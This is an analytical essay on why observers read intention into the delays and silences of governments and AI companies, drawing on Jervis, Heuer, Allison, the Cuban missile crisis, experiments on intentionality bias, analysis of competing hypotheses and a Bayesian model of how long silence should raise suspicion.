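# Misreading ordinary delay as strategy: how observers interpret the lateness and silence of AI companies and governments

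## Why observers see plans behind delays

Outsiders who follow governments and AI companies often have to explain why something is late or why nobody has answered a question. They usually can't see inside the organisation, so they infer a cause from the little that is public. Scholars of international politics and intelligence analysis have studied such inferences since the 1960s, mostly about war and diplomacy. Their main claim is that people tend to see a plan where the cause was procedure, overload, technical failure or an internal quarrel.

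Suppose an AI company has promised to publish a safety report with every new model, but one report comes out five weeks after its model. Perhaps the report contained a bad result and the company wanted customers to get used to the model before anybody read it. Or perhaps two people write these reports, one was on leave, and the lawyers took three weeks to review the draft. Both explanations fit everything an outsider can see on release day.

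If short staffing and slow lawyers caused the delay, it was *mundane*, meaning that nobody chose the lateness or silence as a move against an observer. If the company withheld a bad result, the delay was *strategic*, meaning that somebody chose it for its effect on others, whether to conceal something, gain time or send a message. A *by-product* delay falls between the two. For example, the company might have brought the release forward to beat a competitor, knowing that the report would not be ready. Its managers chose the release date deliberately, but nobody wanted the report to be late.

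Observers *over-attribute* when they give intention more weight as the cause of an event than the evidence supports, and *under-attribute* when they mistake a deliberate delay or concealment for an ordinary one. The theories that follow are mostly about over-attribution.

### Why other organisations look unified

The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) lists fourteen hypotheses about how states misread each other's intentions. The ninth is that actors see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". In Jervis's account, observers fit too many events into one pattern. They are reluctant to admit that an incident falls outside their theory, so they attribute it to whatever cause the theory makes important. They also underestimate how much of the other side's policy comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings,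 or subordinates who ignored their instructions.

His explanation is that observers rarely know how the other side makes its decisions. They see only the finished policy, and it is easier to think of a rational explanation for it than to imagine the meetings behind it. They do this even though they know such an explanation would fail for their own government. An official can spend a month watching two departments fight over a memo and still read a foreign government's memo as the considered view of one person.

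The effect does not seem limited to states. A footnote in *Hypotheses on Misperception* cites work on labour disputes, in which union and management may each wrongly believe the other takes orders from headquarters. It also cites a study of the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined. So there is some reason to expect the same of people who watch companies.

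Jervis returned to the idea in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, under the name *perceptions of centralization*. According to a summary of the book in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of students' study notes, people see others' actions as more centralized, planned and coordinated than they are, and exaggerate their own importance in others' policies. Someone can know that a company has many departments and still assume that somebody there planned for a report to be late. Even a planned delay can have nothing to do with the person waiting.

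Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reached much the same view from the analyst's side. The book collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 for use inside the CIA, and it draws on the cognitive psychology literature rather than on experiments of his own. His chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* begins by contrasting how scientists and analysts judge causes. A scientist can collect many cases and check whether the supposed cause and the effect vary together. An analyst who wants to know what a foreign government intends usually has only one case, in which many things are changing at once. The analyst therefore works like a historian, building a story out of fragments and judging it by whether it is coherent.

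Judging explanations by their coherence creates a bias toward causes that make better stories. Heuer gives the example of Londoners during the Second World War, who had theories about the pattern of German bombing and often relied on them to decide where to live and when to take shelter. A postwar examination found that the clustering of hits was close to random. The Germans presumably did intend some pattern, but their purposes changed over time and they often missed, and Londoners paid attention to the few clusters that suited their theories. The example is useful because the enemy really did have a plan, and the Londoners' mistake was to infer it from where the bombs landed.

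Analysts know that officials blunder, bargain, botch orders and follow routines that don't suit the occasion. Heuer thinks they still leave these causes out of their explanations, partly because accidents hardly make a coherent story and partly because proof of a blunder usually emerges only later, in memoirs and released government files. At the time, an analyst may have plenty of evidence that suggests a plan, such as the other side's speeches and known interests, but almost none that suggests a muddle. The lack of evidence for a muddle is then only weak evidence against one, since the analyst would expect to lack it either way.

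Jervis (1988) warned in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions can be impossible to determine after the fact, even with all the relevant records open.

### Why an unwelcome delay looks hostile

This explains why observers see intention, but not why they see bad intention. Jervis's eleventh hypothesis is that actors explain welcome and unwelcome behaviour differently. When the other side does what an actor wants, the actor overestimates its own influence. For example, American representatives in Russia after the revolution protested to the Bolsheviks about several of their actions, and took most of the credit when the Soviets changed their position. When the behaviour is unwelcome, the actor attributes it to the other side's own motives and, if it does harm, tends to believe that harm was the purpose.

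Heuer describes a general version of this from psychology. People explain the behaviour of others too much by character and too little by circumstances, while they explain their own behaviour almost entirely by circumstances. Much of this difference arises because people know more about the pressures on themselves than about those on others. Personal involvement makes it worse, because participants assume their own conduct was clear and unprovocative, and so blame the other party's character when the expected response does not come. Someone who sent a company a polite question that seemed clear to them, and has heard nothing for a month, is in this position.

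Governments draw the same conclusion after the fact. According to Jervis, when another state unpleasantly surprises decision-makers, they usually think they misread its motives, when they might equally have misread its situation. He suspected that misreading the situation could be the more common error, but he suggested this as something to investigate and did not try to show it.

Hypothesis 8, the broadest of the set, is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. The 1968 article offers little evidence for it. Jervis wrote that there "seem to be more cases" of statesmen who wrongly expected a major hostile act than of statesmen whom an aggressor lulled, but this was an impression, not a count. He did give reasons to expect the tendency. People in some parts of a bureaucracy see suspicion as their job, and officials often feel that they are playing safe when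 they assume the worst. He also pointed out that correcting the error might not be worthwhile. Trusting an enemy may do so much more harm than quarrelling with a harmless neighbour that a decision-maker would sensibly accept many false alarms.

Two governments can each act in good faith and still see hostility in each other's actions. According to Hypothesis 7, actors often fail to realise that their own actions did not turn out as planned. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Both therefore saw hostility in a policy that the other thought of as friendly. A delay can be misread in the same way, because the head of an organisation may sincerely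 believe that a reply went out weeks ago when it did not.

Evidence should correct these errors, but it often doesn't because, according to Hypothesis 14, actors overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit other theories too. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this, but it was also the course for the invasion of Norway that followed. Jervis thought they should have been a little less confident in their interpretation, since the two routes had not yet diverged, but he did not think it was foolish. He concluded that the longer two routes coincide, the more information an observer needs to tell the destinations apart. Ordinary and strategic delay can look alike for a very long time, since a letter left unanswered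 for forty days looks the same whatever the reason.

Jervis was wary of calling every misreading a distortion. He compared the problem to looking with one eye at a ball of unknown size. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina, so nobody would blame the viewer for guessing wrong. Jervis thought that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted each new piece of evidence to what they already believed. Someone who reads strategy into an ordinary delay may have reasoned no worse than someone who guessed correctly.

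### Three ways to explain what a government does

An observer who wants to avoid over-attribution needs to consider explanations other than a plan. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1969) described two alternatives to the usual kind of explanation, which he called Model I, or the rational policy model. Analysts who use Model I treat an event as the deliberate act of a unified government and explain it by finding a goal that would have made the act reasonable.

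In Model II, the organizational process model, an event is the output of large organisations following *standard operating procedures*, fixed routines that are used whether or not they suit the occasion. One of Allison's examples is answering an embassy's cable. Hundreds of people could not act together reliably without such routines, but the routines often make an organisation look sluggish or act inappropriately in a particular case. Leaders choose among the routines available, and Allison thought that they could substantially disturb these organisations but not substantially control them.

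In Model III, bureaucratic politics, the event results from bargaining among officials who want different things and have unequal power, so it may be something none of them wanted.

Allison illustrated the difference with a chess game that an onlooker follows on a screen, seeing the moves but not who makes them. The onlooker naturally assumes that one player is following a strategy. After a few games, the onlooker might consider that several semi-independent organisations each move their own pieces by routine, or that a group of players argue over every move.

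The choice of model also affects what looks puzzling. In the 1960s, American commentators wondered why the Soviet Union was paying for an expensive missile defence while it also seemed to be seeking better relations. Allison observed that the question arises only if one assumes that a single, consistent actor chose both. Many suspicions about late documents start the same way. Observers may wonder why a company that advertises its openness would hold back its report. This is puzzling if a single agent handles both the advertising and the report, but much less so if they come from different departments with different bosses.

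### The missile sites and the two letters

Allison developed the models by studying the Cuban missile crisis, and two episodes from it show how to apply them to real evidence. In the summer and autumn of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, planned to announce them in November, when the United States would be too late to stop the deployment. An American U-2 spy plane photographed a missile site on 14 October.

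Soviet planners took great care to hide the missiles on the voyage, but the units in Cuba put up launch sites that a plane could easily spot. Viktor Yesin served in Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), he writes that only a very small circle of General Staff officers knew about the operation, that none of them were missile specialists, and that they assumed the standard camouflage would do. The standard nets imitated coniferous forest, but the crews had to use them in palm groves, where the trees stood 10 to 20 metres apart. The crews also had to set out the launch equipment in straight lines, and CIA analysts recognised the layout from earlier photographs of missile units inside the Soviet Union. An analyst who assumes that one planner controlled both the voyage and the sites has to find a purpose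 in the visible sites, perhaps that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles early, as a warning or a bargaining offer.

Haste was also a cause, because the leadership had set a deadline of 1 November, which Yesin calls unrealistic. The units arrived late and short of digging equipment, and the men worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain. By 27 October the Americans had found five of the six missile units.

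Model II explains most of this, since an organisation took its usual nets to an unfamiliar place. But the underlying cause was the planners' deliberate decision to keep the missile specialists out for secrecy, and that secrecy spoiled the concealment. In the terms used for delays, the exposed sites were a by-product. Yesin may have an interest in telling it this way, since his account puts much of the blame on staff officers and politicians and rather little on the missile crews. His account also came out 51 years later, which is about what Heuer would lead one to expect. Anybody who suspected the Soviet government of deception in September 1962 was right. But the same operation contained a real deception and a real blunder, so a general verdict on whether the Soviets were scheming would not have explained the nets.

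The second episode involves an actual delay. On 26 October Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a private letter. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) records that a messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy dated its cable 7 p.m. According to the source note printed with another copy of the letter, Khrushchev (1962), the text went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the president's staff, and more than nine of those hours came after the time on the cable. The embassy had marked the cable for immediate action, day or night.

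There is no sign that anyone chose this delay. The embassy had to translate a long letter, then presumably encipher it and send it in pieces. For most of that day, Khrushchev's response was already on its way to the White House. An adviser who took the silence for a Soviet message would have been misinterpreting a delay in the American cable system.

The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, a second letter arrived, this one public. Kennedy's crisis advisers, the ExComm, were meeting when part of the text came in. The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* notes that the terms "varied considerably" from the private letter. The first letter had vaguely offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The second also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*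 describe the advisers' first reaction as consternation and confusion.

The advisers then looked for a story that would connect the two letters, as Heuer says analysts do. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested that harder-line colleagues in the Kremlin had overruled Khrushchev. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, pointed to the Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, who had just publicly mentioned a missile trade. Thompson thought the Soviets might have mistaken Kreisky's remark for an American signal, or might have prompted him to suggest the trade and were now accepting it.

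Thompson's last suggestion closely fits Hypothesis 9, because it treats an Austrian's speech and a Soviet letter as parts of one manoeuvre. Bundy explained the change by a fight inside the Soviet leadership. This is Model III reasoning, which does not assume a unified opponent, but his explanation was probably wrong. Later histories that draw on Soviet records mostly attribute both letters to Khrushchev himself, who decided that he could ask for more.

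### Whether bureaucratic explanations can fail

Bundy's guess points to the main objection to this way of thinking. Any large organisation contains routines, rivalries and tired people. Whatever it does, someone can later find a routine or rivalry that would explain it, and they could have found another if it had done the opposite. Because this kind of explanation fits any event, observers have no reason to prefer it to a plan. It also gives a convenient excuse to any organisation that really is stalling.

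Bendor and Hammond (1992) made a scholarly version of this case in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They admired Allison's work and used it in their teaching, but they found it hard to tell what his models assume, and they thought many of his hypotheses followed only loosely from his stated assumptions. When they sorted models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know, Models II and III could both fall into the same category. They judged Model III too complex in some ways and warned that an overly complex model produces few testable hypotheses. Allison had partly conceded the point in advance by describing his three accounts of the crisis as exercises in generating hypotheses rather than testing them.

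They also thought Model I was too simple, because Allison's rational government mostly has complete information. Real governments don't, and even a unified, perfectly rational organisation may be slow because it is still finding something out. An observer can therefore reject the idea that a delay is a move against them without concluding that the organisation is muddled.

The objection can be answered, more strongly for Model II than for Model III. Allison's rule for Model II is that what an organisation did yesterday best explains what it does today, and what it does today best predicts what it will do tomorrow. These predictions can be wrong. If a ministry took about six weeks over each of its last ten replies, the procedural explanation predicts about six weeks for the eleventh, and a silence of six months counts against it. But an organisation that habitually stalls will also do tomorrow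 what it did yesterday, so a steady record of lateness fits routine and strategy equally well. To tell them apart, an observer needs a point where the two explanations predict different things, as Jervis said of the German ships. If slow lawyers are the cause, a company's safety reports should be about as late when the results are good as when they are bad, whereas concealment should make the reports with bad results later.

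The objection applies to plans as well, because a clever enough strategist could have a reason for any delay. Thompson's theory about Kreisky shows how little evidence an observer needs to propose one. Model III has no counterpart to Allison's rule of prediction, so someone who blames a delay on infighting should have separate evidence of the fight, such as a leaked objection or a resignation, but Bundy had only the two letters.

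## How often the error occurs and whether it can be corrected

It is uncertain how often observers mistake an ordinary delay for a strategic one, and it would be hard to find out. A researcher would need a representative sample of delays, a record of what observers thought at the time, and the true cause of each delay. The cause is usually the hardest to get, because organisations seldom publish it and may not know it themselves.

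Getting a fair sample is also difficult. People rarely record delays that nobody found suspicious, so collections of remembered cases leave out most of the delays that observers judged correctly. They also misclassify successful concealments. If a company blamed a delay on staffing to hide a bad result and nobody found out, a researcher would count the delay as ordinary and anyone who suspected the company as mistaken.

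Research on surprise attacks has a similar problem. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In each, the victims had discounted signs of an attack, so he recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, objected that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases in which analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as bluff or manoeuvres. Without those cases, the study can't show how many false alarms his advice would cause.

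### Ten leaked war plans

The same article by Heuer cites 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, collected by Barton Whaley, who studied military deception. In ten of them, detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five of the fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications.

Four out of five is an over-attribution rate of 80 per cent, but so few cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28 and 99 per cent. The cases were also not a random sample. Whaley collected surprises and deceptions, so his list would tend to miss a defender who believed a genuine plan and prepared in time. War plans also differ from late letters, because half of these plans were forged and there is no reason to think that half of all late letters are late on purpose.

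The ten cases are still useful because they contain both errors. Heuer attributes these errors to people fitting new information to what they already expect. A deceiver can design a fake to match those expectations, whereas a genuine plan may well contradict them. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to make its other double agents more credible by discrediting a German agent it had turned, but the Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved. In November 1977, by contrast, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat did visit, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

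Heuer suspected that false alarms like the Israeli one are common and that historians neglect them because successful deceptions make better subjects. But he also wrote that analysts often avoid asking whether they are being deceived, because once they admit they may be, they have to doubt all their evidence. He reported that American intelligence officers disagreed about whether analysts were suspicious enough, and he saw no objective way to measure this.

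### Whether people assume intention by default

In a laboratory, experimenters can control what caused an act, or at least choose acts whose usual cause is obvious. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people initially take every act to be intentional and need extra mental effort to see it as an accident. In the first of three studies, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. Half had 2.4 seconds per sentence and half had 5. For acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the group given more time.

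In the second study, participants described the ambiguous acts in their own words, without a reminder that the acts might be accidents, and read more of them as intentional. This is closer to the position of someone who notices a late document, since nobody gives that person a list of possible causes. In the third study, a memory test, people who had sorted sentences into intentional and unintentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had sorted them by pleasantness. Rosset took this as a sign that accidents require more thought.

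The effect of hurry is small, and some of it may be due to carelessness. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, repeated the first study with 294 people. The hurried group said that usually accidental acts were done "on purpose" 32 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the unhurried group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the hurried group also made more mistakes about sentences with only one sensible answer, such as one about a man sneezing from allergies. For acts that people usually do on purpose, the hurried group gave slightly fewer "on purpose" answers, 68 per cent against 73. Both sets of answers were closer to fifty-fifty, as they would be if some people were guessing. When Eisenkoeck removed the participants who had got several of the obvious sentences wrong, the gap for deliberate acts disappeared but the gap for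 accidental acts remained, at 28 against 23 per cent, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Another replication, Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow's *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (2012), mostly failed. It did not find more "on purpose" answers under time pressure, and participants responded faster to unintentional acts than to intentional ones. Eisenkoeck's account of the data gives Rosset a little more support, since the effect was absent for the usually accidental acts but appeared when the two kinds of ambiguous sentence were combined.

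Some researchers have used videos instead of sentences, in case the wording was responsible. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants watched clips of a finger strapped to a key. The experimenters told them that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a hidden mechanism pulled the finger down, but in every clip it was the mechanism. Participants judged the movement intentional in about 62 per cent of trials in the laboratory experiment (42 people) and about 61 per cent in the online one (323 people). Some of them had to remember a string of digits at the same time. On Rosset's theory this should have made them less able to override the assumption of intention, but it made no significant difference.

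The 60 per cent figure may not reflect a mistake. Nobody had told the participants how often the machine would pull, and a finger nearly always moves because the person moves it. Without other information, it was sensible to lean toward intention for that reason.

The result also depends heavily on the video. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) showed 41 participants clips of bent and straight fingers moving. They saw intention in about 67 per cent of the movements with a bent finger, which looks like a finger pressing a key, but in only about 27 per cent of those with a straight one. The average is slightly under half, so there was no general lean toward intention. Participants also saw intention less often when a bent finger took longer to move, in 60 per cent of movements that began after about 1.6 seconds compared with 72 per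 cent of those that began after 0.4 seconds. I would not build much on this for governments, whose delays are far longer, but it does show that lateness need not suggest a plan.

Most of these experiments concern simple acts rather than ones like publishing a report. In *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, Monroe, Reeder and James (2015) ran five studies that compared simple acts with more abstract ones. People saw simple bodily acts as intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind, but their judgments of more abstract acts depended on context and on what they thought the person wanted. Delaying a safety report is an abstract act in this sense, unlike typing an email, so an observer's judgment of the delay should depend mostly on what they already believe about the company.

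Observers also differ in how readily they see intent. Brotherton and French found in *Intention Seekers* that people who read ambiguous events as intended were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. The people who write most about a company's silences may be more suspicious than others who notice them, so a survey of published suspicions could exaggerate how suspicious observers are in general.

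### What remains of the attribution error

Part of Heuer's case rests on separate research into whether people explain behaviour by character or by circumstances. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, explained this research to intelligence analysts with a well-known experiment. Some students wrote difficult quiz questions on subjects they knew well and put them to other students, who did badly. Onlookers knew who had written the questions but still rated the questioners as far more knowledgeable, because they made too little allowance for the advantage of choosing what to ask.

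This supports the claim that observers neglect circumstances, but it doesn't show that they think delays are planned. An observer who blames a late report on a company's character might conclude that the company is sloppy. That may be unfair to an overworked staff, but it isn't over-attribution in the sense used here, because a company can be sloppy without meaning to be.

Heuer also claimed that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry, and the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests. In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled the results of 173 studies. The average effect was close to zero, and it fell to zero after he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A few supportive experiments from the early 1970s had been cited for decades, while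 many studies with null or opposite results were no longer discussed. Arkes and Kajdasz still cited one of those early experiments in 2011.

The asymmetry does not hold up as a general rule, but Malle did find it for negative events, and its reverse for positive ones. An unwelcome delay is a negative event, so this part of Heuer's argument may still hold for such delays. Malle's finding also fits Jervis's hypothesis that people explain welcome and unwelcome behaviour differently.

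Joshua Kertzer, Carly Wayne and two colleagues found that groups were as susceptible as individuals to biases that can make foreign policy more hawkish, including the tendency to see intention. In their three large experiments, it made little difference whether a group had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did about as badly as homogeneous ones. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette that "groups may be just as likely as individuals" to push policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). A committee's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an analyst who suspects a plan is right.

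### People who trust silence too much

Experiments on disclosure seem to point the other way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) had pairs of participants play a game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

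Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, so receivers who heard nothing should have guessed a low number. Many were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, at least until repeated feedback showed them the numbers that silent senders had withheld.

These results are compatible with over-attribution, because the game doesn't test whether observers can tell a deliberate silence from an ordinary delay. Senders in the game are silent only by choice, never because of legal review, lost mail or absent staff. The receivers' mistake was to underestimate how bad the hidden number was. An observer of a real company could wrongly assume that a silence was deliberate and also underestimate how bad the news behind a deliberate silence usually is.

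Prior beliefs probably matter too. The receivers had no history with the senders and no particular reason to distrust them, whereas intelligence analysts often study adversaries. If people fit evidence to their expectations, as Heuer argued, they should be too trusting or too suspicious of silence depending on whether they already trusted the sender. The ten war plans are consistent with this.

Attention may also explain some of the difference. Heuer described an experiment in which people were given a diagram of the ways a complex system could fail, with some branches removed, and did not notice how much was missing. Most customers of an AI company would not notice a missing safety report either. Specialists who watch for the report would notice, and Heuer thought that people who watch for a particular event overestimate its probability. If so, the public would mostly attribute too little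 delay to strategy, and specialists would mostly attribute too much. This is a guess, but it fits both sets of findings, and researchers could test it by asking both groups to explain the same delay.

### What audits of forecasts measure

Intelligence analysts might be better at this than students in experiments, since there is good evidence that some of them forecast well. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts, and according to Arkes and Kajdasz their stated confidence was off by about 15 percentage points on average. Canadian intelligence analysts did far better in a 2009 study by David Mandel. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and when their probabilities were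 off, it was mostly because they were too cautious.

Arkes and Kajdasz suggest reasons for the Canadians' success. They had thought about their subjects for a long time, and colleagues and superiors reviewed their judgments. Their forecasts also concerned specific events within a set period, so they could find out whether they had been right.

Analysts rarely get such feedback on their judgments about why a delay happened. An analyst may correctly forecast that a ministry will miss its deadline but be wrong about the reason. An audit would count the forecast as a success, and the analyst might even take it as proof of the mistaken explanation. These audits show that analysts can be accurate and well calibrated, but they don't measure how often analysts mistake ordinary delay for strategy. Measuring that would require recording the probability analysts assign to each possible cause, then checking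 those probabilities once the internal files are opened.

Existing records may not contain what such a study needs. The anthropologist Rob Johnston did 489 interviews for the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005) and found that American analysts had no standard method. Most often they brainstormed briefly, starting from earlier analysis, which tended to confirm earlier views. The finished version of such a report may not show whether anyone considered a mundane explanation. Johnston began the interviews four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had no earlier baseline to compare them with, so they may partly reflect the mood then.

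### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer noted in 1981 that biases usually persist even when experimenters explain them and urge participants to compensate. Extra information often raises analysts' confidence without making them more accurate. He also doubted that greater alertness to deception would help much, since an alert analyst may throw out whichever evidence doesn't fit.

Heuer's own remedy was a procedure called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst begins by listing all the reasonable explanations, preferably with help from people who see the matter differently, and then lists the important evidence, including evidence that is missing. Next, the analyst draws a table and works across each row, asking whether that item fits each explanation. For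 the safety report that came out five weeks late, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Mundane | Strategic | By-product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The report came out five weeks after the model | fits | fits | fits |
| The company has not explained the delay | fits | fits | fits |
| The last four reports had good results and were just as late | fits | fits poorly | fits |
| A former employee says the report was ready before the release | fits poorly | fits | fits poorly |

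The analyst removes the top two rows because they fit every explanation and so can't help choose between them. These are probably the facts that first made people suspicious. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it over the one with the most evidence for it. Here each explanation has one item against it. Next, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few items. In this table it depends heavily on what the former employee said, and if that person is wrong, strategy becomes the weakest explanation. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and names future events that would change the assessment, such as a report with bad results that comes out on time.

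The procedure is less reliable when one of the explanations is a plan, because almost any evidence can fit a plan. Suppose the analyst decides that a clever company would delay *every* report, so that a late one would reveal nothing. The third row now fits the strategic explanation, and the analyst chooses it because no evidence counts against it. Choosing the explanation with the least evidence against it can therefore favour the one that is hardest to contradict. The analyst can limit this by writing down in advance what a strategic delay would look like, and by counting each extra assumption against the explanation that needs it.

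Nobody had tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) extensively when Arkes and Kajdasz wrote in 2011, and later trials have been discouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with calculable correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the undue influence of the order in which information arrives.

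Neither trial asked participants to explain a delay, and more thorough training might produce better results. But there is little evidence that ACH corrects the error. The table may still be worth drawing, because analysts have to write down the mundane explanations and others can see how they reached their conclusion.

Simpler methods have somewhat better support. In an experiment that Arkes and Kajdasz describe, people answered two-choice questions and said how confident they were. Asking them for a reason in favour of their answer changed nothing, but asking for a reason against it brought their confidence much closer to their accuracy. Someone who suspects a company of stalling could take a minute to write down the best reason to think it isn't.

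Averaging separate judgments can also help. In a related analysis, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent, while ACH had not improved accuracy. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but if every analyst leans toward seeing a plan, the average will too.

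When observers share a bias, they need a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the organisation. Tetlock's experts did substantially worse than simple rules, such as predicting that an event will be as frequent in the next five years as it was in the last five. The equivalent for a late safety report is to check how late the company's earlier reports were before considering why this one might be late.

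## How much a delay or a silence should change an estimate

An observer can use a record of past delays to make a first estimate of how often lateness is strategic, called a *base rate*. The observer then has to decide how much the current delay should change that estimate.

Suppose an agency sends a request to each of 100 foreign ministries, and ten of them have decided to stall for at least three months. The other 90 follow their ordinary routine, and each open request has about a 5 per cent chance of being answered on any given day. The average routine wait is then 20 days, though some requests wait much longer. On day 10, about 55 routine requests and all ten stalled ones are still open, so an open request has about a 15 per cent chance of being a stalled one. By day 40, only about 12 routine requests are still open, and the chance is 45 per cent.

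Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single request. It is simplest in odds, which here means the chance of strategy divided by the chance of routine, so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9:

> odds of strategy on day t = prior odds × (chance of no answer by day t if stalling ÷ chance of no answer by day t if following routine)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A stalling ministry will certainly be silent on day 40, while a routine one is silent with probability e^(−40/20), or 0.135. The ratio is therefore 7.4. Multiplying prior odds of stalling of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45 per cent.

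The economist Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), calls news neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Neutral news should not change an estimate. Silence on the first day is almost neutral, because hardly anyone replies that fast. Even months of silence would be neutral if a stalling ministry deliberately matched the usual reply time.

### Why the normal speed matters most

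The table gives the chance that a request is being stalled, starting from an estimate of 10 per cent, under four assumptions about routine replies. In the last two rows, 15 per cent of routine files get stuck and are never answered, and the mean applies to the rest.

| Routine replies | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 40 | Day 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of 20 days | 15% | 23% | 45% | 69% |
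| Mean of 5 days | 45% | 86% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Mean of 20 days, 15% stuck | 14% | 19% | 30% | 37% |
| Mean of 5 days, 15% stuck | 30% | 40% | 43% | 43% |

If the other side's ordinary delays average 20 days, an observer who thinks they average five and starts out 10 per cent sure of a plan will be 99.7 per cent sure after 40 days of silence. An observer who knew the true average would have to start out 98 per cent sure to end up that certain. A mistaken prior matters less. For an observer who knows the true average, starting at 20 per cent instead of 10 raises the estimate on day 40 from 45 to 65 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how well the observer knows the other side's normal speed.

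It is easy to misjudge how quickly replies normally come, even with data. Suppose an analyst sends out a batch of requests, waits 20 days, and averages the waiting times of the replies received so far. If the true mean is 20 days, this average will be only about 8.4 days, because it leaves out the slower replies. An analyst who relied on that figure would be 93 per cent sure of stalling if a request was still unanswered on day 40. The analyst can correct the error by counting every open request as a wait of *at least* 20 days. People who judge the usual wait from memory probably make the same error, because they remember the answers they got and leave out the requests that are still open.

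Allowing for stuck files limits how far suspicion can rise. A letter may go to the wrong department, or to somebody who has since left. If this happens to 15 per cent of routine requests, the estimate on day 40 falls from 45 to 30 per cent, and it cannot pass 43 per cent however long the silence lasts. The allowance also reduces the error when an observer has the speed wrong. The observer who expects replies in five days reaches 43 per cent on day 40 instead of 99.7. I find this the most useful result in the table, since an outsider may have no idea how fast a ministry works but can be fairly sure that it sometimes loses things.

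The example also makes stalling easier to detect than it usually is, because its stallers never answer. Real stallers often send some kind of reply. If half of them would have replied by day 40, the estimate without stuck files drops from 45 to 29 per cent.

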